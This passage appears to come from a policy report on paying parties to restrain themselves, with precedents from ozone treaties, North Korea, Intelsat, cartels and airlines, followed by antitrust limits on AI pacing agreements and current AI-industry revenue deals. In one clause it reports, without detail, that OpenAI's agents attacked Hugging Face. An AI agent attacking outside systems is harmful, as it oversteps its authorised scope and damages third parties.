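The protocol also required members to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and later rules restricted exports of CFCs and trade in products containing them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country outside the agreement would have had to make its own CFCs and sell its refrigerators mainly at home.

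These restrictions weakened the usual incentive to free-ride. A country outside the treaty still benefited from the ozone layer that others were protecting, but it stood to lose customers and suppliers, and more of them with each country that joined. Almost every country signed, so members rarely had to impose the restrictions, and their effect is hard to separate from the Fund's. Most plausibly, each helped the other work. China and India could have demanded far more money if they had not faced the trade threat, and many poor countries would have seen that threat as bullying if no money had been offered.

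HFCs provide a partial test, because the ban on trading them with non-members does not begin until 2033. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the HFC rules anyway, including China and India. But many had only just begun to cut HFCs, so they had given up little by ratifying.

Members report their own production and consumption, and scientists can check the world total by measuring the air. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down on illegal factories. Atmospheric measurements of HFC-23 still do not match what countries report. The Multilateral Fund has agreed to pilot projects to improve this monitoring, according to its *Landmark decisions define 98th meeting executive committee*.

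Measuring the air can reveal cheating without any government having to let an inspector in, but it is slow, and it often shows that somebody is cheating well before it shows who. That delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, which changes over decades, but a developer that cheated on an AI agreement for several years before being identified would probably have won by then.

Despite these weaknesses, the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances has reached 99.5 per cent, according to KT Press, and the ozone layer is recovering.

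### North Korea: reactors for a freeze

In the early 1990s North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon whose fuel could yield plutonium for nuclear weapons, and was building two larger reactors that could eventually have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. In October 1994, after a crisis in which the United States considered bombing the site, the two governments signed the Agreed Framework.

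North Korea agreed to freeze the small reactor and the plant that separated plutonium from its fuel, and to stop building the other two reactors. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would stay on site. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two modern reactors by a target date of 2003. These are less convenient for making weapons. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year to replace the energy it was giving up. Both sides promised to move towards normal political and economic relations.

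The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium to deliver the reactors, which were expected to cost about $4.6 billion. South Korea agreed to pay roughly 70 per cent of that and Japan $1 billion. The United States paid for most of the oil. The construction was formally financed by a loan, which North Korea was supposed to repay over 20 years without interest.

The sequence was meant to protect both sides. The oil arrived in instalments while the freeze continued. North Korea kept its old facilities and had to dismantle them only as the new reactors neared completion. Before the consortium delivered the key nuclear parts, North Korea had to let the IAEA investigate how much plutonium it had made. This order let each side stop if the other did, which is sensible when neither trusts the other, but it also meant that neither gave up much it could not take back.

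The reactors soon fell behind schedule. The governments argued over their design, who would pay, and North Korean provocations, including a submarine that ran aground on the South Korean coast in 1996 with commandos aboard. Construction began in 1997, but workers did not pour the first concrete for the reactor buildings until August 2002, a few months before the original target date for completion. Oil deliveries were also often late, because Republicans in Congress disliked the deal and were slow to provide the money.

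North Korea complained about these delays and about American sanctions, most of which remained until 2000. The United States suspected that North Korea was still working on weapons elsewhere, and in 1998 accused it of hiding a nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. American officials visited in 1999, around the time that Washington promised more food aid, and found empty tunnels. The visit settled that suspicion, but North Korea may also have learned from it that it could trade inspections for aid.

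In October 2002 American diplomats accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium, a second way to make material for a bomb. They believed the North Koreans had admitted it, but North Korea later denied having done so. The consortium stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, restarted the reactor, and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The consortium abandoned the half-built reactors in 2006, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon that October.

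Both accusations had substance. The reactors were years late, and North Korea had bought enrichment technology from a Pakistani network, although how far its enrichment work had got by 2002 is still disputed. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a working enrichment plant.

Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea still made no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years, and the two larger reactors decayed so badly during the freeze that they never operated. The freeze, which inspectors could watch and oil deliveries paid for as it went along, worked quite well. The deal failed on the hidden programme and on the large reward, which both sides had reason to doubt would ever arrive.

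A bigger or faster payment might not have saved the agreement. The reactors could replace lost electricity, but the government feared invasion and also wanted weapons to ensure its survival, which oil could not do.

### Intelsat: why a leader shared its satellites

In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead in communications satellites. The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a company set up under American law, raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any treaty existed. In August 1964 the United States nevertheless joined with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to create a jointly owned system, later known as Intelsat.

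The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) tied almost everything to each member's quota. A member with a 10 per cent quota paid 10 per cent of the construction costs and had the same share of the satellites, the votes and the return on capital. The first quotas are listed below, with costs based on the treaty's initial estimate of $200 million.

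| Member | Quota (%) | Share of construction costs ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 122.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| France | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| Canada | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Australia | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| Italy | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Japan | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Ten others | 5.7 | 11.4 |

The quotas reflected forecasts of each country's use, based on international telephone calls. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that wants AI policymakers to consider copying Intelsat, the count also included domestic calls spanning more than 2,000 kilometres. This raised the American share by bringing in calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam.

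Everyone who used the satellites paid a charge, part of which covered operating costs. The rest was divided among the members by quota, to repay their capital with a return. If the capital part of the charges came to $20 million and the United States accounted for half of the use, it would pay $10 million and receive $12.2 million, since its quota was 61 per cent. A country that used more than its quota was in effect renting capacity from those that used less.

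Members could also use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for the Intelsat system. The rule excluded rockets, so the United States kept the most militarily sensitive technology to itself. When bids were equally good, contracts were supposed to go to members' companies in rough proportion to their quotas.

### How the votes worked

New members could together take at most 17 per cent of the quotas, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion. The treaty set the initial American share at 61 per cent, so that share could not fall below 83 per cent of 61, or about 50.6 per cent. Forethought gives an initial share of 60.1 per cent and a minimum of 50.5, but 83 per cent of 60.1 is about 49.9, so the treaty's figure of 61 is more likely to be right.

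The United States could win an ordinary vote by itself if enough other members attended. On fourteen kinds of major decision, such as the satellites' design and the budget, it also needed 12.5 points from other members. On certain urgent matters, this fell to 8.5 if the members were still deadlocked after 60 days. The other members had only 39 points between them, so they could not pass a major decision without the United States.

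These thresholds were carefully chosen. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so with their help the United States could eventually overcome European opposition on urgent matters. Britain had 8.4, just too few to provide the extra votes alone. To reach 12.5, the United States needed some European support. Forethought reports that the members made most decisions unanimously, which may mean that they cooperated well or that they knew beforehand how a vote would go.

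The 1964 terms were explicitly temporary. The permanent terms, set out in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect in 1973 and replaced the negotiated quotas with shares based on each member's use. A country whose use doubled had to buy a larger part of the system and usually gained votes, so the formula adjusted as circumstances changed, unlike SACU's early percentages. It also reduced arguments over prices, because a member whose share of ownership matched its share of use would get back about what it paid in capital charges.

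The new terms capped any one country's votes at 40 per cent, whatever its use, and divided the excess equally among the other board members. A major decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four board members, or the support of all but three members regardless of votes. The United States, which had previously needed a few allies to get its way, could now block the first route alone if it held the full 40 per cent, but it needed three other board members to block the second.

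### What the United States got in return

Forethought finds that the US government committed to an international system before consulting other countries, so foreign pressure does not explain the decision. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but recognised that they lacked the technology.

One motive was prestige. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into orbit, and a shared global network offered the United States a quick success in a field where it was ahead. The American government also wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did. Sharing the network gave it a political benefit that acting alone could not have, because those countries would have been less welcoming to a system that the United States openly owned.

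The United States also needed other countries' cooperation more than its technical lead suggests. Every country the satellites would serve needed ground stations, and governments had to agree on radio frequencies. Even a satellite owned entirely by the United States would have been of little use for calls to France if France refused to connect them.

A third, domestic motive was that setting up Intelsat let the US government choose the satellite technology. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own system, which would have served mainly rich countries. The government preferred satellites in much higher orbits, which stay above the same point on the ground and could cover poor countries with simpler ground stations.

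In return, the United States mainly gave up future influence. Everyone expected its lead to shrink, so American negotiators agreed to renegotiate later in exchange for control while the main technical choices were still open. Both sides benefited, as the first satellite went up in April 1965, the system covered every continent by 1969, and the allies got their larger say in 1973. The trade would be much harder in AI if the leader expected its advantage to grow, because it would be giving up influence in the years when its votes were worth most, and its rivals would doubt that it would ever agree to a cap.

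Intelsat also had to charge every customer the same rate for the same kind of service. This subsidised poor countries whose routes carried little traffic, though few users would have noticed. The arrangement worked while Intelsat had almost no competitors. Once regional satellites and undersea cables started to take its profitable customers, it had to cut prices for everyone. Rich countries lost interest, and in 2001 the members privatised it. A leading AI developer that subsidised poorer members through cheap access could face the same problem, because a competitor outside the agreement could offer lower prices to the customers who fund the subsidy.

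### Observation, timing and outsiders

The conditions that made these agreements easier or harder to keep differed sharply.

| | Could others observe compliance? | When did the benefits arrive? | Could members exclude outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seals | Yes, from ships and marked skins | An advance, then a share every year | Largely, through ports and imports |
| Ozone | Yes in total, but slow to find the source | Grants as factories converted | Largely, through trade restrictions |
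| North Korea | Plutonium yes, enrichment no | Oil during the freeze, reactors at the end | No, a foreign network sold it technology |
| Intelsat | A rival satellite was easy to see | Returns as customers used the system | Yes, by refusing access to the satellites |

The difficulty of observing North Korea's nuclear program is the most worrying precedent for AI. A large training run needs a data centre full of chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can look for, as they did at Yongbyon. Research into more efficient training methods is harder to observe, like enrichment, because a small team can do much of it in an ordinary building. If an agreement paid a developer to limit only its largest training runs, the developer could move its best researchers to work the inspectors were not watching and still collect the money.

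The timing of payment also affected how much the parties had to trust each other. Canada and Japan received cash at the start, but the United States recovered it from a catch that it controlled, and they would lose their later shares if they resumed hunting. The Fund could refuse a country's next grant. North Korea's main reward was nearly a decade away, and each delay made it less believable, as models of the commitment problem would predict. Its experience supports the earlier case for paying in stages while the restraint lasts.

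Excluding outsiders was easiest where members controlled the market. Sealers could hunt without the convention's permission, but they needed somewhere to sell their catch. Countries already in the Montreal Protocol bought most of the world's refrigerators. Members of an AI agreement could similarly refuse to sell chips to outsiders or buy their AI services. A start-up that rents American chips and sells to American companies would find it very hard to stay out of the agreement. China could stay out much longer because it makes some of its own chips and has a huge home market, and it might respond to the restrictions by becoming self-sufficient instead of joining.

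## Payments between rival companies and competition law

Companies, unlike the governments that divided seal skins and satellite votes, cannot make their own bargains lawful. A company that pays a competitor to sell less, or to stay out of a market, will usually break competition law (called antitrust law in the United States). Some companies have done it anyway, and a few of their secret agreements included compensation rules that operated for years without a court to enforce them.

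### How cartels compensated their members

*How Do Cartels Operate?* (2006), by the economist Joseph Harrington, describes how price-fixing companies ran their agreements, drawing largely on the European Commission's findings. In the 1990s the makers of lysine (an additive for animal feed), citric acid and several vitamins secretly fixed their prices and gave each member a sales quota. Members reported their sales to one another, and any that had exceeded its quota by the end of the year was supposed to buy from members that had sold less than theirs.

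In an invented example, two companies have quotas of 60 and 40 tonnes, a tonne costs 4 to make, and the cartel price is 10.

| | Larger company's profit | Smaller company's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both sell exactly their quotas | 360 | 240 |
| The larger sells 70 tonnes and the smaller 30 | 420 | 180 |
| The larger then buys 10 tonnes from the smaller at 10 | 360 | 240 |

The purchase put both companies back where the quotas would have left them. If the larger company had won its extra customers by cutting its price to 9, it would have ended up with only 290, so cheating would have cost it money. The purchase also looked like ordinary trade between manufacturers, which made it easier to hide than a cash payment.

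This rule deals with breaches of the quotas but does not help to set them. For vitamins A and E, the companies based quotas on their shares of sales in 1988. Newcomers had to compete for a quota. Archer Daniels Midland, an American company, entered the lysine market with a very large plant and drove prices down. Its spare capacity let it credibly threaten to produce more, and the established Asian producers eventually conceded it a substantial quota.

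The agreements on vitamins A and E lasted about a decade, which suggests that rivals can keep up payments to each other. But the cartels that investigators uncover may not be typical, and these companies could count tonnes of product, while AI research has no equivalent unit. The cartels were also vulnerable to outsiders. The vitamin C cartel broke down in 1995 as Chinese producers who had never joined it took its customers.

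### Airlines that share revenue legally

Some airlines openly coordinate with their rivals, as the vitamin makers did in secret. American Airlines and British Airways, for example, set fares and schedules together on transatlantic routes and share the revenue, whichever of them flies the passenger. The industry calls this "metal neutrality" because neither airline is supposed to care whose aircraft, or metal, the customer chooses.

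Suppose two airlines agree to divide a route's revenue 60 to 40. If the first collects 720 and the second 380, the first is entitled to 660 of the combined 1,100, so it pays the second 60. Many real contracts share only the growth over each airline's revenue in a base year, which protects what each had before.

These airlines can do this because the US Department of Transportation may grant antitrust immunity to international alliances. The Department can approve an agreement that would substantially reduce competition only if the agreement meets a serious transport need or brings important public benefits that less restrictive means could not achieve. Northwest and KLM received immunity in 1993, after the Netherlands had opened its market to American carriers. American and British Airways received theirs in 2010, on the condition that they make take-off and landing slots at Heathrow available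 to competitors.

Without immunity, a similar arrangement can be illegal. American and JetBlue coordinated their schedules and shared revenue on flights in Boston and New York, mostly on domestic routes. A federal court ruled against them in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2024.

AI developers could ask Congress for a similar system of approval. However, the airlines argued that cooperation would give passengers more connections and cheaper through fares, whereas developers in a pacing agreement would be asking permission to offer their customers less, at least for a time.

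### Paying a competitor to hold back

Irish beef processors tried something closer to a compensated slowdown. They had far more slaughtering capacity than they needed, and a consultants' report backed by the government recommended that many plants close. In 2002 the ten largest processors formed the Beef Industry Development Society to cut the industry's capacity by about a quarter. The companies that stayed would compensate those that left, which would dismantle their plants, keep the land out of beef processing for five years and stay out of the Irish industry for two years.

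The money was to come from the remaining companies, which would pay a levy of €2 for each animal they slaughtered up to their usual volume and €11 for each animal beyond that. A company that usually slaughtered 50,000 animals would pay €100,000. If it grew to 60,000, it would pay another €110,000.

In 2008 the European Court of Justice held, in case C-209/07, that the scheme's object was to restrict competition. Regulators therefore did not have to prove that it had raised prices, and the industry's difficulties did not change the scheme's object. The Court also objected to the higher levy because the levy discouraged efficient companies from taking customers from others. It left the Irish courts to decide whether the scheme's benefits could justify an exemption, but the processors abandoned that argument in 2011.

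Dutch brick makers also had more factories than they needed, and they agreed that companies that closed plants would receive compensation financed by the industry. In 1994 the European Commission exempted the agreement for five years. It accepted that coordinating the closures would remove the least suitable capacity sooner and make it easier to look after the workers, while customers would still have a choice of suppliers.

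The brick decision shows that European law does not rule out paying for restraint. But the Commission no longer grants such exemptions on request, so companies have to judge for themselves whether they qualify. They cannot qualify if they eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. A pacing agreement would work best if it included every frontier developer, but including them all might make it fail this condition.

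The leading American case on paying for delay is *FTC v. Actavis*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2013. Solvay sold AndroGel, a testosterone drug, and several companies wanted to sell cheaper copies. Solvay sued them for infringing its patent and then settled. Actavis agreed to keep its version off the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, and Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies said most of the money was for marketing help. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said the help was worth little.

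In FTC v. Actavis (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled five to three that settlements in which a patent holder pays a challenger to delay its product are neither automatically illegal nor safe just because there is a patent, so judges must examine each one. A large payment with no good explanation suggests that the patent holder doubts its patent and is sharing its monopoly profits with the challenger. A payment that covers saved legal costs, or real services at a fair price, is easier to defend. An AI leader that paid a rival to delay its models would be in a weaker position than Solvay, the patent holder in Actavis, because it would have no patent that might have kept the rival out anyway.

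### Applying the law to a pacing agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. One is a "naked" output restriction, an agreement whose only purpose is to make competitors produce less.

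Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause could fall into that category because it is formally an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. He adds that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties, would also help to prove an illegal agreement.

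Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers pause if their model, or a similar one, fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, while a formal pact carries the most risk. In an intermediate version, each company would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

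The wording and structure of an agreement also matter. According to Holland & Knight, a court would view companies that jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables very differently from companies that promise to slow down together.

The rule of reason might not protect a pause either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. The engineers' rule also governed how they set fees, whereas a pause would apply directly to the dangerous activity. Still, lawyers would have to advise companies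 on existing precedent, and anyone who won an antitrust suit could collect three times their damages.

Compensation would probably add to the risk. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), two companies had sold competing courses for Georgia's bar exam. One left the state in return for $100 per student and 40 per cent of any of the other's revenue above $350 per student. The price of the remaining course rose from $150 to more than $400, and the Supreme Court held the agreement unlawful on its face. Giving a trailing developer a share of revenue if it gave up training frontier models would look uncomfortably similar. The levy on computing capacity described earlier, which would return the proceeds according to past use, also resembles the cartels' year-end purchases.

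| Arrangement | Likely antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers fund safety research together but set their own timetables | Fairly low, under the rule of reason |
| Each signs a contract with a common auditor that can order pauses | Uncertain |
| Developers agree to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
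| Developers agree to pause, and one pays another | Higher still, and easier to prove |
| A statute requires the pause | Low |

The row on payments is an inference from the bar-exam and drug cases, since no court has ruled on paid restraint in AI.

The purpose of a payment could affect how competition law treats it. In the earlier example of a prize of 100, an agreement that locked in the leader's advantage raised its expected payoff from 56 to 81. Of that gain of 25, 16 comes from a lower risk of disaster and 9 from the trailing developer's smaller chance of winning. An antitrust court would worry about the 9. If the leader paid its rival to accept such terms, it would in effect be paying for weaker competition as well as for safety.

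A frozen lead would need no payment, so companies might prefer it to a locked-in one for both legal and financial reasons. If they did need a transfer, one tied to a specific safety cost, such as an auditor's fees, would be the easiest to defend. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists shared computing capacity for safety testing among the useful forms of cooperation, partly because it would help smaller labs. Sharing this capacity would be a modest side payment in kind and would not require the recipient to stop competing.

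### Buist v. Anthropic

Consumers have already sued over pacing, although no company has paid another to slow down. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They seek triple damages and a court order to end the coordination.

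The plaintiffs' evidence is unusual for a conspiracy case because it is nearly all public. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, finds no internal documents or confidential witnesses in the complaint. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also use the public discussion of antitrust law to argue that the companies knew of the legal risk and went ahead. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman said two days later that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and the next day the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

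CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports the plaintiffs' argument that competitors may not decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept the need to slow down for safety but call the companies' cooperation a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption.

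None of the four companies immediately answered reporters' requests for comment. SpaceXAI later tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026). By 16 November the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That decision did not settle whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

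The plaintiffs may find the alleged agreement hard to prove. Praising a rival's essay is not the same as promising to follow it, and Musk had said that research was unlikely to slow. Lehane's statement is more useful to them, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. The subscribers would also have to show that they would have had better models without the alleged agreement, even though OpenAI had its own reasons to pause after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A signed pacing agreement with a schedule of payments would remove much of the doubt about whether an agreement existed.

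The companies also face a suit for failing to slow down. On 12 November, four non-profit groups asked a California state court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. If the groups won, the court order would let the companies all pause without an agreement between them.

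### Whether safety cooperation needs an exemption

Felstead thinks that legal uncertainty discourages even cooperation that would probably survive a challenge. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only models they had already released, possibly because they feared attention from regulators. It also identifies a problem in OpenAI's charter, which promises that the company will stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. The promise to stop competing could count as OpenAI's own decision, but the assistance would presumably need the other company's consent, which could make the arrangement an agreement to restrict output.

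Holland & Knight likewise tre
 antitrust as the main legal obstacle to pacing, and advise companies to involve the government. They add that directors would have to consider their duties to shareholders, which would be a concern for a company proposing to pay a competitor.

Officials have sometimes been more relaxed. In 2014 Bill Baer, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Edith Ramirez, then chair of the FTC, issued a joint statement on cybersecurity. They said that antitrust law did not prevent companies from sharing technical information about threats if the sharing was properly designed. By the same reasoning, AI developers could exchange test methods and reports of dangerous incidents without an exemption.

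That seems right for sharing information and for embedded evaluators, which Holland & Knight note do not require competitors to coordinate. It does not apply to an agreement on how fast to develop AI, let alone one that includes payments. Even for cybersecurity, Congress apparently found the officials' assurance insufficient and passed an explicit exemption the following year. Consumers and state attorneys general can still sue despite an assurance from federal agencies.

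### Ways round the obstacle

**A statutory exemption** would give companies the most freedom to design their own transfers. Felstead suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses. The act currently excludes agreements that restrict output. He would allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a process that is transparent, temporary and open to review. To permit compensation, Congress would probably have to mention payments explicitly. It would also have to override state antitrust laws. The exemption could not protect companies from a European case like the one over Irish beef.

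**Government mediation** would be quicker but offers less protection. The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement and say whether it intends to challenge it, though other plaintiffs could still sue. Informal encouragement protects companies even less. In the 1930s, large American oil companies propped up petrol prices by buying surplus fuel from small refiners that had nowhere to store it. They argued that federal officials had known and approved. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that this was no defence without the formal approval the law required. A company that relied on the White House accord to justify a joint slowdown could lose for the same reason.

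The Defense Production Act provides a stronger form of mediation. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims if officials follow set procedures. The government used it during the pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The act is meant to secure what the country needs for its defence, so a court might doubt that it covers an agreement to produce less. The president must also be willing to use it, and Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

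Regulation avoids most of the competition-law problem, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution, though in June he thought it was the least likely in the near term. Democrats have since won control of Congress and are stressing the need to regulate AI, but Trump could veto a bill.

A government can also organise compensation that companies could not lawfully arrange alone. In 2003 the United States spent about $46 million to buy out 91 trawlers that caught groundfish off the Pacific coast. The remaining fishers approved the plan in a vote, and most of the money was a loan that they would repay through a fee on their catch. The buyout resembled the Irish beef processors' plan, but it had a basis in federal law. Congress could similarly tax the leading AI developers to compensate those that lost most from a limit on development,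 although it could also simply impose the limit.

**An agreement between states** would be needed to include China, and each government could then order its own companies to comply. In 1981, under American pressure, Japan limited its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year. The US Attorney General advised that Japanese carmakers following their government's orders would probably not violate American antitrust law. The limit made Japanese cars scarcer and more expensive, so American buyers in effect compensated the carmakers for selling fewer. An AI treaty might have the same effect if it allowed developers to charge more for models they had already released.

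Of these options, regulation gives companies the best legal protection within one country. An exemption is better only if the companies need to negotiate transfers that a legislature would not design for them.

### Whether pacing protects incumbents

The American Conservative charges that pacing would shield established companies from newcomers, a kind of harm that antitrust law exists to prevent. The Irish levy would have had this effect by making it expensive for any processor to grow beyond its usual size. Companies that agree to slow down also have an opportunity to discuss prices and customers. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese state newspaper China Daily compared Amodei's plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

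One argument for a capability ceiling is that it restricts the leader first, which gives newcomers a chance to take its customers. Another is that developers racing each other may cause a disaster that harms far more people than high prices would. Felstead wants competition law to allow some coordination but opposes a general exemption, because the industry is already concentrated and companies could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion.

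Under a common limit on the speed of AI development, newcomers would stay behind. Compensation does not solve this, because a leader can pay the trailing developers it knows about but not start-ups that don't exist yet, and customers who would have benefited from more competition get nothing. Rivals who share the gains from a slowdown also have less reason to end it.

A regulator could borrow some protections from the airline system. It could approve a pacing agreement for a fixed period, forbid members to coordinate on prices or customers, and require them to admit any developer on published terms. It could also require members to give something up to newcomers, as American Airlines and British Airways had to give up slots at Heathrow. AI developers might have to sell computing capacity or access to their models to smaller competitors at a regulated price.

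## Revenue shares and ownership stakes in the AI industry today

AI companies already pay one another very large sums, and the US government has asked for a share of some chip sales. These payments buy capital, computing capacity or permission to sell, and none was designed to compensate a developer for slowing down. They are still examples of terms between unequal parties, and some of those terms changed as one party found better alternatives.

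### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its only provider of cloud computing. The Information reports that under their original agreement, OpenAI owed Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue through 2030. Microsoft in turn paid OpenAI 20 per cent of what it earned by selling access to OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud service.

The two companies have since loosened the arrangement three times.

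| Terms from | OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft | What OpenAI pays |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Rents capacity only from Microsoft | 20% of revenue through 2030 |
| January 2025 | Can rent new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declines to supply it | 20% |
| October 2025 | Can rent capacity anywhere, but must sell some products only through Azure | 20%, until experts confirm that OpenAI has built AGI |
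| April 2026 | Can sell all its products through any cloud, usually after launching them on Azure | 20% through 2030, up to a cap |

OpenAI and Microsoft defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft* reports that OpenAI gained more independence from Microsoft in October 2025, partly by promising to buy $250 billion of Azure services. In April 2026, Microsoft announced that it would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share and that OpenAI's payments would continue "at the same percentage but subject to a total cap" (Microsoft, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that a source told CNBC the percentage was still 20.

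The rate therefore stayed the same while OpenAI's dependence fell, but the cap may greatly reduce the total OpenAI pays. Reuters (2026) relayed a report, which it could not verify, that the cap is $38 billion. At 20 per cent, OpenAI would reach that limit after earning $190 billion, so the cap would save it money only on revenue beyond that. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives an estimate that the cap saves OpenAI $97 billion through 2030, which implies revenue of about $675 billion and an average rate below 6 per cent.

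One explanation for Microsoft's concessions is that OpenAI had alternatives. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI already had deals with the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google. The Amazon deal was worth $50 billion, and Microsoft had considered suing over it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). In the turn-taking model of bargaining, an outside option changes the terms only if it is better than staying, and Amazon's $50 billion probably was.

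A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, in the article that The Irish Times carried, that the company "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights* explains that under the earlier terms, OpenAI could have stopped paying Microsoft once it reached AGI. It could also have cut off Microsoft's access to its technology. The earlier contract therefore contained the commitment problem, because the payments would have ended just when OpenAI had won the race. A trailing developer negotiating compensation might sensibly make the same trade and accept a smaller share that the leader's success could not cancel.

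A capped share also works like a fixed debt once revenue is high, which suits a payer that expects high revenue. If OpenAI believed it would earn $675 billion and Microsoft did not, OpenAI would value the cap highly, while Microsoft would expect to give up fairly little by agreeing to it.

### The US government's share of chip sales

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for permission to export them. HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved* reports that President Trump raised the rate to 25 per cent in December, when he allowed sales of the more powerful H200 chip.

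The 15 per cent deal had a doubtful legal basis because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control law forbids fees for processing licence applications. The 25 per cent charge avoids both prohibitions by taxing imports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the rules require chips bound for China to be tested in the United States first, so the government can collect a tariff when they enter the US. Jacobs's *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips* identifies the authority as Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. Chips that stay in American data centres are exempt.

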